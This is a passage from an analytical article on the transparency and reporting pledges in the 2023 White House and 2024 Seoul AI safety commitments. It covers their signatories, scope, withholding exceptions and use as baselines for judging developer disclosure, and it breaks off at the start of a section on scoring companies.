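# Transparency pledges in the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul AI commitments as baselines for developer disclosure

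## The two pledges and the company frameworks they concern

The White House voluntary AI commitments of 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 are two sets of promises that artificial intelligence companies made to governments about how they would test, secure and release their most capable products. The Biden administration obtained the first set in Washington in July 2023. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea obtained the second, from a more international group of companies, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Both sets deal mainly with matters other than openness, such as cybersecurity, labelling AI-generated images and research into social harms. But each also includes promises about what companies will disclose, which outsiders can use to hold them to account.

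The White House reporting pledge, the sixth of the eight 2023 commitments, commits companies to publishing reports on significant new models. The Seoul transparency outcome, the last of the three "outcomes" in the 2024 commitments, concerns openness about how a company carries out the rest of those commitments and what role it gives to outsiders. Together they form a baseline, the minimum any company that signed both has promised to disclose.

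### Terms

An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, images, computer code or other output. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines "frontier" models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A frontier model of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, therefore drops out of the category as better models appear. The White House's 2023 commitments also cover only models above a threshold, but the threshold differs between the July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the version for the companies that joined in September.

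Red-teaming is the use of adversarial techniques to exploit any deficiencies in a system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). For example, a red-teamer might spend days trying to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the company then learns how well its safeguards held.

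A model card, which some companies call a system card, is a document that a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits, intended uses and test results. Neither pledge uses either term (the White House pledge mentions "reports" and "transparency reports"), but a model card is the usual place to look for the information the companies promised.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. It is broader than a model card because it applies to the company's future models as well as its present ones. Companies give their frameworks different titles, such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, and Frontier Safety Framework. A disclosure term is a sentence in a framework that promises to tell the public or another outside party something. A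 company can write a detailed framework with hardly any disclosure terms, so the existence of a framework is little evidence of transparency.

### Who signed, and when

The White House announced its commitments on 21 July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the start-ups Anthropic and Inflection. Eight more joined on 12 September 2023, in a round that the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented as a bridge to government action. This second group was more mixed, including Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, and business software firms such as Salesforce and Adobe. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced on 26 July 2024 that Apple had also signed, becoming the 16th and last company to do so.

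The Seoul commitments already existed by then. The AI Seoul Summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in England. (Some press reports wrongly date the Seoul summit to February 2024.) On the opening day, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* listed 16 companies that had agreed to the commitments. The final White House total was also 16, by coincidence, but the membership differs a good deal. The Seoul companies included Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

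Every Seoul signatory pledged to publish a safety framework by the next summit, to be held in Paris in February 2025. Four companies signed just before that deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK government's official page for the commitments, records the addition of new organisations in an entry dated 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. That same day, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

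| Companies | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Cohere, IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 |
| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | Not a signatory |
| Apple | July 2024 | Not a signatory |
| G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI | Not a signatory | May 2024 |
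| Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI | Not a signatory | February 2025 |

Ten companies signed both sets of commitments, and the full baseline applies only to them. Apple and Adobe promised reports on their models but never promised a safety framework. The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more complicated than the table suggests. It never signed the White House commitments, but the Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of existing best practices, which includes public reporting on capabilities and limitations in nearly the same words as the heading of the White House reporting pledge. A company that signed only in Seoul therefore still made a more limited version of the 2023 promise.

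### Where the first frameworks fall

Three leading developers published safety frameworks before the Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024. Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, two months after it joined the White House commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December 2023. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the first version of the framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on 17 May 2024.

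The Seoul commitments cannot be the reason Anthropic and OpenAI first decided to publish a framework, because both had already published one. In its announcement, the UK government asked companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". In the same release, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, welcomed the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices like the framework OpenAI had adopted the year before. On that account, the early frameworks had some influence on the pledge. Google's case is harder to judge because it published its framework four days before signing, when it presumably knew what the pledge would contain.

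All three frameworks did come after the 2023 White House commitments, but that is weak evidence that the commitments led to them. The White House asked for reports on individual models, not a company-wide policy with risk thresholds, so a framework is not an obvious response to its request. The pledge may still have shaped particular disclosure terms in the frameworks, but only a comparison of the wording can show whether it did.

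Most other Seoul signatories had no framework when they signed, so there is a stronger case that the pledge made a difference for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tracks the results in a public index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As of December 2025, it listed 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and then Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten months after the Paris deadline, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) had not published one. METR placed IBM and Samsung between these two groups. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

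### What "voluntary" means here

Both sets of commitments are voluntary, since no law obliges a company to sign or comply. Neither text contains a penalty or creates a body to check on the signatories. On the day the White House commitments were announced, O'Brien and Miller (2023) pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ee and O'Brien questioned how much force such promises would have without legislation.

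In the July 2023 text, the White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, whereas the Seoul text has no end date. The July text does not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide that this condition had been met.

The United States has one indirect route to enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a company that breaks a public promise may face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair and deceptive business practices and has previously treated broken public promises as deceptive. The strength of this threat depends on whether anyone can prove a breach, which the 2023 text makes difficult. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White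 House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) found that the commitments contain no criteria that would settle whether a company has done enough. A regulator would therefore have to supply a standard that the signatories never agreed to.

The 2023 commitments have also outlasted the executive order on AI that built on them. President Biden issued the order in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but, as Wang and colleagues observe, nobody undid the commitments. They were the companies' own statements, whereas an executive order directs federal agencies, so rescinding the order did not withdraw them.

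The evidence is mixed on whether the companies still feel bound by their pledges. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website, a change spotted by the watchdog group The Midas Project (*Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them. OpenAI (2025) restated its support for the Seoul commitments in a progress update before the Paris summit, and Anthropic still included them on its page of voluntary commitments in July 2026.

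The 2023 commitments are easy to confuse with a separate White House agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump at the end of September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. It too is voluntary, as CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Unlike the 2023 commitments, it soon acquired a timetable. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Meeting the 2026 agreement does not fulfil the 2023 reporting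 pledge.

### Judging a company without a referee

No official body checks whether companies keep their commitments, so researchers, journalists, customers and legislative staff have to do it, using only what companies choose to publish. This makes the disclosure pledges unusually important. Wang and colleagues point out that the reporting pledge is the only one of the eight White House commitments under which companies promised to make their information public. A company could keep the other seven without publishing any evidence that it had.

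Using the pledges as baselines starts with their wording, particularly whether each promise is firm or carries a withholding exception, a clause that lets a company keep information back for reasons such as safety or commercial secrecy. Scoring a company then requires turning loose sentences into yes-or-no questions and deciding what counts as proof. Comparing a safety framework with the pledges means finding its disclosure terms and checking whether they promise more or less than the baseline. Judging the pledges' influence is harder because it requires estimating what the company would have written if it had never signed. The most practical task is to check which documents a company published for a single model release, what they left out, and how long after the model became publicly available they appeared.

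## What the White House pledge asks companies to publish

The White House reporting pledge is the sixth of eight commitments and consists of a heading and three sentences. A sentence in commitment 1 adds to it, and two clauses before the list of commitments set which models it covers and how long it lasts. The second group of companies signed a version with an identical commitment 6 but a different scope clause.

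### What a report has to contain

In the White House's July 2023 text, companies commit to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each such release therefore needs its own report, and a general web page about a company's approach to safety is not enough. The commitment also covers models rather than products. If a company lets an existing chatbot browse the web and make purchases, the risks change, but the company doesn't have to publish a new report because it hasn't released a new model.

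The next sentence lists four things the reports "should include". The first is the safety evaluations the company conducted. A company that ran few tests would have little to report, although commitment 1 narrows this gap by requiring internal and external red-teaming for major releases. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether a company must give the results of its evaluations or only name them, because the word "results" appears only later, with adversarial testing. The preamble favours the stricter reading, since it describes a duty to assess biological, cybersecurity and societal risks and to make the results public. The preamble is not a commitment, but it is good evidence of what the White House intended.

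Reports should also cover significant performance limitations that affect what the model is suitable for. If a model often invents legal citations, for example, its report should warn lawyers not to rely on it for court filings. A standard warning that AI makes mistakes is much less useful, and when Wang and colleagues scored companies on this pledge, they gave credit only for limitations specific to the model.

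The pledge requires only "discussion" of societal risks, such as effects on fairness and bias, so a company could comply with a few paragraphs and no measurements. According to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), the Group of Seven's code of conduct for AI developers, from the same period, has similar reporting provisions but extends them to evaluations of risks to human rights, which the White House pledge does not mention.

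The last item is the results of adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, but only testing that a company did to judge whether the model was fit for deployment. Red-teaming done purely for research, or after release, seems to be excluded.

The heading of commitment 6 adds the model's capabilities and its appropriate and inappropriate uses. Wang and colleagues treated the heading and the list as a single promise, which seems right because the heading states the commitment and the sentences below it give the details.

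In commitment 1, companies also promise to disclose "their red-teaming and safety procedures in their transparency reports (described below)". Commitment 6 contains the only reports described below, so the same document should explain both how a company tested its model and what it found. An account of procedures might include who did the testing, how long they had, and which harms they tried to produce. Commitment 1 names five areas that testers should give significant attention to:

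- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting the model to tools and other systems
- the model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

Readers can use these areas as a checklist for a report's procedures section. A year after the pledge, many reports would have failed it. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that outsiders knew neither the results of companies' red-teaming nor exactly what they were testing for. Companies had promised to disclose the results in commitment 6 and the procedures in commitment 1.

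| What to look for | Where the promise appears | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Commitment 6, heading | "Publicly report" |
| Appropriate and inappropriate uses | Commitment 6, heading | "Publicly report" |
| Limitations | Commitment 6, heading and list | "Publicly report"; "should include" |
| Safety evaluations | Commitment 6, list | "Should include", with an exception for dangerous capabilities |
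| Societal risks | Commitment 6, heading and list | "Including discussion of"; "should include" |
| Results of adversarial testing | Commitment 6, list | "Should include" |
| Red-teaming and safety procedures | Commitment 1 | "Commit to publicly disclosing" |

### What companies may keep back

The pledge's one exception to disclosure is that companies should report safety evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A dangerous capability is an ability that could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The exception makes sense because a full record of a test in which a model helped plan the production of a toxin might help a poisoner.

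The exception is fairly narrow. It does not mention trade secrets or commercial harm, and it does not cover limitations or societal risks. The phrase "to the extent" also implies that a company should withhold only the hazardous details and publish the rest. For example, a company could report that biologists had tested a model and found that it gave little help with weapons, but leave out the questions they asked. Leaving out biology altogether would be harder to justify.

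The exception appears beside dangerous-capability evaluations but not adversarial testing, so its scope is less clear for work that is both, such as red-teaming a model for help with biological weapons. It makes sense to apply the exception to both, since the same details are hazardous whichever term is used.

The larger weakness is that each company decides what is responsible to disclose and need not mention that it has withheld anything. If a report contains no results on cyberattacks, readers cannot tell whether the company ran no tests or withheld the results.

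The official July 2023 fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes reports on AI systems that will cover both security and societal risks. It leaves out the withholding exception and the limit on which models are covered, so anyone who relies on it will think the companies promised more than they did.

### Which models are in scope

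The July 2023 text applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The pledge therefore did not commit companies to publish reports on models already in use when they signed.

The White House's September 2023 version replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company", probably because few of the eight new signatories were competing to build the world's most powerful model. Under the July clause, a business software firm such as Salesforce might never have had to publish a report. The new introduction also says that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI, which gives a firm that builds on another company's model some room to argue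 that it should report less.

The new clause may not apply to the first seven companies. The White House's September announcement presents the eight newcomers as a second round and does not extend their terms to the earlier group. OpenAI's reprint of the commitments, *Moving AI governance forward*, contains the July clause. Wang and colleagues describe the September wording as a general change to the scope of the commitments, and they scored all 16 companies the same way. On a strict reading, though, the first seven are still under the July clause.

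An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a single scale could measure overall ability. In 2023, GPT-4 leads the industry with a score of 100, and a company whose best model scores 80 signs the commitments. Two years later, the industry leader scores 150. The company, whose best model still scores 80, releases a new flagship that scores 120. A month later, it releases a smaller, cheaper model that scores 110.

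If "current" means at the time of each release, the July clause covers neither model, because both trail the industry leader. The September clause covers the flagship, which beats the company's previous best, but not the smaller model, which falls short of the flagship. If "current" instead means at the time of the pledge, which is also possible, both clauses would cover both models, since both beat GPT-4 and the company's own best model of 2023.

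| Scope clause | Meaning of "current" | Report due on the flagship (120)? | Report due on the smaller model (110)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | At release | No | No |
| July 2023 | At the time of the pledge | Yes | Yes |
| September 2023 | At release | Yes | No |
| September 2023 | At the time of the pledge | Yes | Yes |

Both readings of the July clause have problems. Its list of named models suggests a fixed bar, but that would now cover many ordinary models, and Ee and O'Brien understood the announcement as explicitly aimed at the frontier. If the bar moves with the frontier, a company must report only when it overtakes every rival, so the second-best developer could keep releasing models without publishing anything. The September clause names no models, so a moving bar fits it better. But it refers to the best model a company has "produced", whether or not the public can use it.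 A company that kept its strongest model for internal use could argue that a weaker one it released was out of scope.

The safest way to judge a company is by its most capable new release, which is in scope on three of the four readings. Wang and colleagues likewise scored each company's flagship model, though they acknowledged that other models might be in scope. A missing report on a smaller model is weaker evidence that the company broke its promise.

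A dispute of this kind arose in April 2025, when OpenAI launched its GPT-4.1 family without a system card. According to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025), OpenAI said the models outperformed some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". That defence is reasonable under the July clause if the bar moves, but it probably fails if the bar is GPT-4 as it stood in July 2023. The word "overall" also makes the clause hard to apply, because the pledge gives no way to weigh a model's lead in programming against weaker results elsewhere.

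### What the pledge leaves open

The pledge sets no deadline, so a company that publishes its report two months after a release has not missed one. Delay still works against the pledge's purpose. The companies acknowledged in the same commitment that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and people who use a model before its report appears lack that understanding.

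The pledge also does not prescribe a format or a level of detail, so a model card, a research paper or a blog post could all serve as the report. The law firm WilmerHale's commentary *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* pointed out in 2023 that companies had not agreed how often to publish or how detailed to be, and that commitment 1 contains no common set of tests. Readers could therefore be unable to compare the results of two companies that both report testing for cyber capabilities.

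The pledge asks for a report only when a model is publicly released, so companies need not report on models they use only internally. Commitment 3 covers unreleased models, but it concerns protecting them from theft. The pledge is less clear about models offered to a few selected customers as a preview. A company could say that a preview is not yet a public release, even if the customers are large businesses that use the model in their work.

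The release must also be "significant", which the text does not define. Commitment 1 instead uses "major" for the releases that need red-teaming, and does not define that either. In practice the company decides, and it need not announce or explain its decision. A minor update to a model is presumably not significant, but companies often improve their models in small steps that can add up to a large change.

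Reports need not explain why a company decided to release a model. Ee and O'Brien observed that the commitments do not specify how red-teaming results should inform that decision, or whether outside experts would test the model immediately before deployment rather than an earlier version. A report could therefore list serious problems found in testing but leave readers unsure whether the company fixed them, judged them tolerable, or had tested a different version from the one it released.

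### How long the pledge lasts

Both versions of the text have the same expiry clause, under which companies intend the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The companies are stating an intention, which is weaker than a promise to continue until then. A law that has passed but not yet taken effect would not end the commitments.

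The pledge ends when regulations cover substantially the same issues, which need not mean imposing the same duties. A law that required less detailed reports could therefore arguably end the pledge and leave the public with less information than before. It is also unclear whether the eight commitments expire together. A law on model reports would not address watermarking, so it would make sense for only the reporting commitment to lapse, but the clause refers to the commitments as a whole.

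The Joint Commitment of September 2026, which Duball described as a continuation of self-regulation, cannot trigger the clause. Legislation might, and Anthropic already publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

Companies do not have to announce that they consider the pledge over. Anthropic's assurance in March 2025, reported by People of Color in Tech, implies that the company did not then consider the commitments expired. In July 2026, Anthropic still promised on its transparency page to publish a model or system card, or an addendum to one, with each new model family. The page's entry on public reporting linked this practice to the Group of Seven's code and two pledges from Seoul, but not to the White House commitments. Anthropic may regard the 2023 pledge as expired, or it may have thought that citing the other three was enough.

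## What the Seoul commitments ask companies to publish

The Seoul text, published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, contains four separate promises to disclose. In the opening section, companies promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and to announce any later change of approach, with reasons. In paragraph VII, they promise public transparency about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how outsiders are involved. Each promise needs its own check because a company can keep one and break the others.

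### The framework and later changes to it

Only the promise to publish a framework has a deadline. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, Britain had already encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. In Seoul, companies promised to do so by a set date, though several missed it.

Paragraphs II to IV set out most of what a framework should contain. A company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of what would cross them. It also has to describe the safeguards that will keep its models below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, published as the summit closed,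 mentioned only how developers would measure risks, and a framework limited to that would omit most of these requirements.

The definitions add that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". If a company's threshold is "significant help with a biological attack", nobody else can tell whether a model has reached it unless the company also explains how much help is significant.

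Companies may change their approach without anyone's approval, but they must publish the change and their reasons. This applies to all eight paragraphs of the Seoul text, so a company that decides to disclose less about its testing should announce that too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, notes that the leading laboratories revise their commitments unilaterally. The Seoul text does not specify whether companies must announce a change before it takes effect. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) ends with a change log that could hold such notices, but recording a new threshold there without explaining it would not fully meet the commitment.

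### Transparency about what the company did

Paragraph VII concerns "implementation", so a company can't satisfy it just by publishing a framework. If the framework promises tests for help with cyberattacks, the company should later tell the public whether it ran them, how close the model came to the threshold, and what safeguards it added. Paragraph II already requires companies to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold, so they should have this information.

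OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024, shortly before the summit, shows that a company can have a framework without this kind of transparency. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that OpenAI had announced that the model posed medium risk or less under its Preparedness Framework, but had not published its evaluations or the summary scorecard it had promised. Without these, readers could not check the rating.

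The paragraph is vague about the form of disclosure. Unlike the White House pledge, it does not ask for a report on each model, so a company could argue that an annual update covering several models is enough. It also sets no date. Some of what it covers is hard to report on. Paragraph V asks companies to keep investing in their ability to manage risk, and paragraph VI asks them to assign responsibilities and sufficient resources. The forum post gave up on scoring either. A company could still publish useful details, such as which committee approves releases and how many people work on evaluations.

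Companies might also owe some disclosure before a model exists, because paragraph I covers risk assessment "before and during training" where appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what they could disclose at that stage, to the public or only to governments, including the expected dates of training, the model's expected capabilities, and which outside bodies will test it and for how long. Evaluators could then plan their work, and after the release anyone could compare the company's plans with what it did. Belfield is proposing a way to apply the commitments, and a company that publishes nothing before training has not clearly broken them.

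### The role of outsiders

Paragraph VIII asks a company to explain "how, if at all" external actors help assess its models' risks, judge whether its framework is adequate, and check whether it follows the framework. The words "if at all" mean that the company promises only to explain this, not to involve anyone, as the forum post pointed out. The paragraph is easy to misread, and Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, summarised it as meaning that companies should engage external actors in all three activities.

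The paragraph later figured in a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company would keep this promise if it announced that no outsider had any role, but would break it if it hired outside testers and never mentioned them. A company that involved no outsiders might still fall short of other parts of the text, since paragraph II asks for input from trusted actors when setting thresholds, and the opening section includes external red-teaming among the practices that companies affirm.

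In its 2026 framework, Microsoft promises to disclose how qualified third parties take part in its capability evaluations "where applicable". If Microsoft published nothing about third parties for a particular model, readers could not be sure that none had taken part. Paragraph VIII calls for companies to say so when no third parties are involved.

### The White House list, restated

The opening section of the Seoul text also has companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices". The eight practices that follow are the headings of the eight White House commitments, in the same order and mostly in the same words. (They are separate from paragraphs I to VIII, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls "eight safety commitments".)

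| White House heading | Change in the Seoul version |
|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external red-teaming | Refers to "severe and novel threats"; no mention of societal risks |
| 2. Information sharing | No mention of who shares or what they share |
| 3. Protecting unreleased model weights | None |
| 4. Outside discovery of vulnerabilities | "Incent" becomes "incentivize" |
| 5. Identifying AI-generated audio and images | No mention of watermarking or provenance |
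| 6. Public reporting | No mention of societal risks, fairness or bias |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Covers frontier models only; no mention of bias or privacy |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | "Society's" becomes "the world's" |

The Seoul commitments keep the White House promise to publicly report a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. They omit the sentences that follow this promise in the White House text, which require a report for every significant release and list its contents. They also omit the promise in White House commitment 1 to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures.

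This short version is the only part of the 2023 reporting pledge that applies to the ten companies that signed only the Seoul text. Paragraph VII restores part of what is missing, since the results of tests for severe risks are evidence of how a company carries out paragraph I, but it adds little on subjects such as bias. xAI could probably publish a model card that doesn't discuss bias without breaking a promise, whereas Google would break the White House pledge if it did the same for a model the pledge covers.

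The list also matters to the ten companies that signed both sets of commitments, because the Seoul text has no expiry clause. If a new law ended the 2023 pledge, their Seoul promise to report capabilities, limitations and uses would still stand.

### The exception in paragraph VII

Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information insofar as publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The word "insofar" limits the exception to information that meets this balancing test, so the company should publish the rest.

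The wording leaves it unclear whether the disproportion test applies to risk as well as to commercial information. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk, however small, would justify secrecy. Companies could then withhold much of what they promised to publish, because almost any fact about their safeguards could help an attacker a little. It seems more sensible to weigh both kinds of harm against the public benefit.

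Security illustrates the risk ground for withholding information. A company may want to show that its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are hard to steal, but a full description of its defences would help thieves. Belfield suggests that the company could state publicly whether it considers its security sufficient to meet its commitments, and give its home government the details, including its level on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Some companies have published their RAND level, which makes it harder for others to argue that revealing theirs is too dangerous. Belfield is also doubtful about keeping the locations of the largest data centres secret, since these sites are increasingly obvious and satellite images often show their power supply.

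The amount of computation a company uses to train a model can be a commercial secret. Competitors could use the figure to estimate the company's costs and the model's abilities, and the public could use it to anticipate those abilities and the energy the training will consume. Belfield thinks companies must weigh these interests but does not say which should take precedence. Partial disclosure would often be reasonable. For example, a company planning a training run of 500 septillion operations could announce beforehand that the run would exceed 100 septillion, give its government the exact figure, and publish that figure once the model was on sale and rivals had less to gain from it.

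Other reasons for secrecy fit the exception poorly. It does not mention the risk of being sued or the cost of preparing documents, which Belfield expects to be small because companies already hold the information. Companies often describe their training data as commercially sensitive, but Belfield notes an allegation that disclosure could also expose their use of copyrighted material. The case for withholding the names of outside testers is even weaker, since companies tend to publish them in system cards anyway.

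As under the White House exception, the company decides for itself whether the test is met and need not reveal that it has withheld anything. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes self-reporting without external verification as the only accountability mechanism for such commitments. At the time, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* called the transparency promise limited because of the exception. In the same article, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. The summary at the top of the UK government's press release mentions public transparency but not the exception.

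A company should still share information it keeps from the public with "trusted actors", including its home government or a body that government appoints. The text defines a home government as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. For Google this is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. The British government helped obtain the commitments, but an American company could decide that Britain was not a trusted actor. The promise is also weaker than the rest of paragraph VII, since companies "should" share these details "as appropriate".

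Outsiders can rarely see whether this sharing happens, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but three had not yet provided access, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. Written frameworks can also be vague about sharing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for sharing information with governments and industry peers, because the framework listed ways of working with outsiders but was not specific enough about what the company would share and when.

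The exception is broader than the White House pledge's exception, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and does not mention commercial secrets. But it applies only to paragraph VII, so it does not excuse a company from publishing a framework, explaining the role of outsiders or announcing changes. It also does not weaken the White House pledge. A company that signed both and withheld a model's limitations because rivals might exploit them could perhaps defend itself under paragraph VII, but not under commitment 6.

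### Which models count as frontier

The Seoul text covers only frontier models, which must "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Suppose again that the industry's best model scores 150 on some scale of overall ability and a company's flagship scores 120. The company can easily say that it has no frontier model, so the commitments cover nothing it makes. A model that scored 148 would be harder to classify. The plural in "the most advanced models" suggests a leading group, but each company decides whether its model belongs to that group.

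The Seoul commitments reach further than the July 2023 White House pledge in two respects. They cover even models that only match the industry frontier, whereas the pledge covers only models that surpass it. They also apply before release, because paragraph I covers the whole life of a model. According to the forum post, the commitments unfortunately do not specifically address a company's internal use of its own models, which could be risky if the models help to develop more AI.

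It is less clear whether a company with no frontier model has to publish a framework. The framework is meant to show that a company develops its frontier models responsibly, and a company without any has little to show. On the other hand, every signatory agreed to publish one by a fixed date, and a framework is mainly a plan for future models. I would give more weight to the second argument if the company still intends to build frontier models.

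Inflection AI, one of the signatories without a framework, may no longer be in scope. Tech Brew (2025), in an interview with chief executive Sean White, recalled his earlier statements that the company was no longer focused on next-generation frontier models. That is a plausible reason for having no framework, but readers should not have to infer it. A company that believes it is no longer in scope could say so publicly and name the models it compared with its own.

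A company behind the frontier can also publish a modest framework. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for such developers. It starts with preliminary tests that need few resources and has separate measures for frontier models. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) instead presents the company's general AI governance as aligned with the "core objectives" of the Seoul commitments. Microsoft avoids some of the uncertainty about which models count as frontier models by screening any model that falls under the frontier rules of applicable laws, such as the EU's AI Act. Outsiders can check a legal definition more easily than a company's opinion of how its model compares with its rivals'.

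### The baseline in five questions

Readers can ask the same five questions about either pledge and about a company's own framework. A company that signed both pledges has made the commitments in both columns, so it is still committed to publishing what it promised under one pledge even if the other allows it to withhold that information.

| Question | White House reporting pledge | Seoul commitments |
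|---|---|---|
| What does the company publish? | A report on each significant new release, covering capabilities, limitations, uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial test results. Commitment 1 adds red-teaming and safety procedures. | A safety framework; how it carries out paragraphs I to VI; what role outsiders play, if any; changes of approach, with reasons. The restated list adds capabilities, limitations and uses. |
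| For which models? | Public releases more powerful than the industry frontier (July 2023 text) or the company's own best model (September 2023 text) | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, including before release |
| By when? | No deadline | The framework by the Paris summit of February 2025; no deadline for the rest |
| What may it withhold? | Details of safety evaluations, in areas such as dangerous capabilities, that it would be irresponsible to publish | Under paragraph VII only, information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
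| Who else does it tell? | Nobody under commitment 6; commitment 2 separately promises work towards sharing information with companies and governments | Trusted actors, including its home government, which should receive the withheld details "as appropriate" |

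## Scoring companies against the White House reporting pledge

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to score companies on the White House commitments. The 16 signatories averaged 64% on the reporting pledge, compared with about 53% across all eight commitments. Most of their points on the pledge came from describing what a model can do and how customers may use it, information that companies have commercial reasons to publish anyway. They averaged only 35% on the parts of the pledge that deal with testing and risk.

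### How the study worked

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text turned into a yes-or-no question. Seven of them cover public reporting. For each indicator, a company got one point if the researchers found public documents showing that it had done what the excerpt describes, and zero otherwise. Scoring all 16 companies required 480 judgements.

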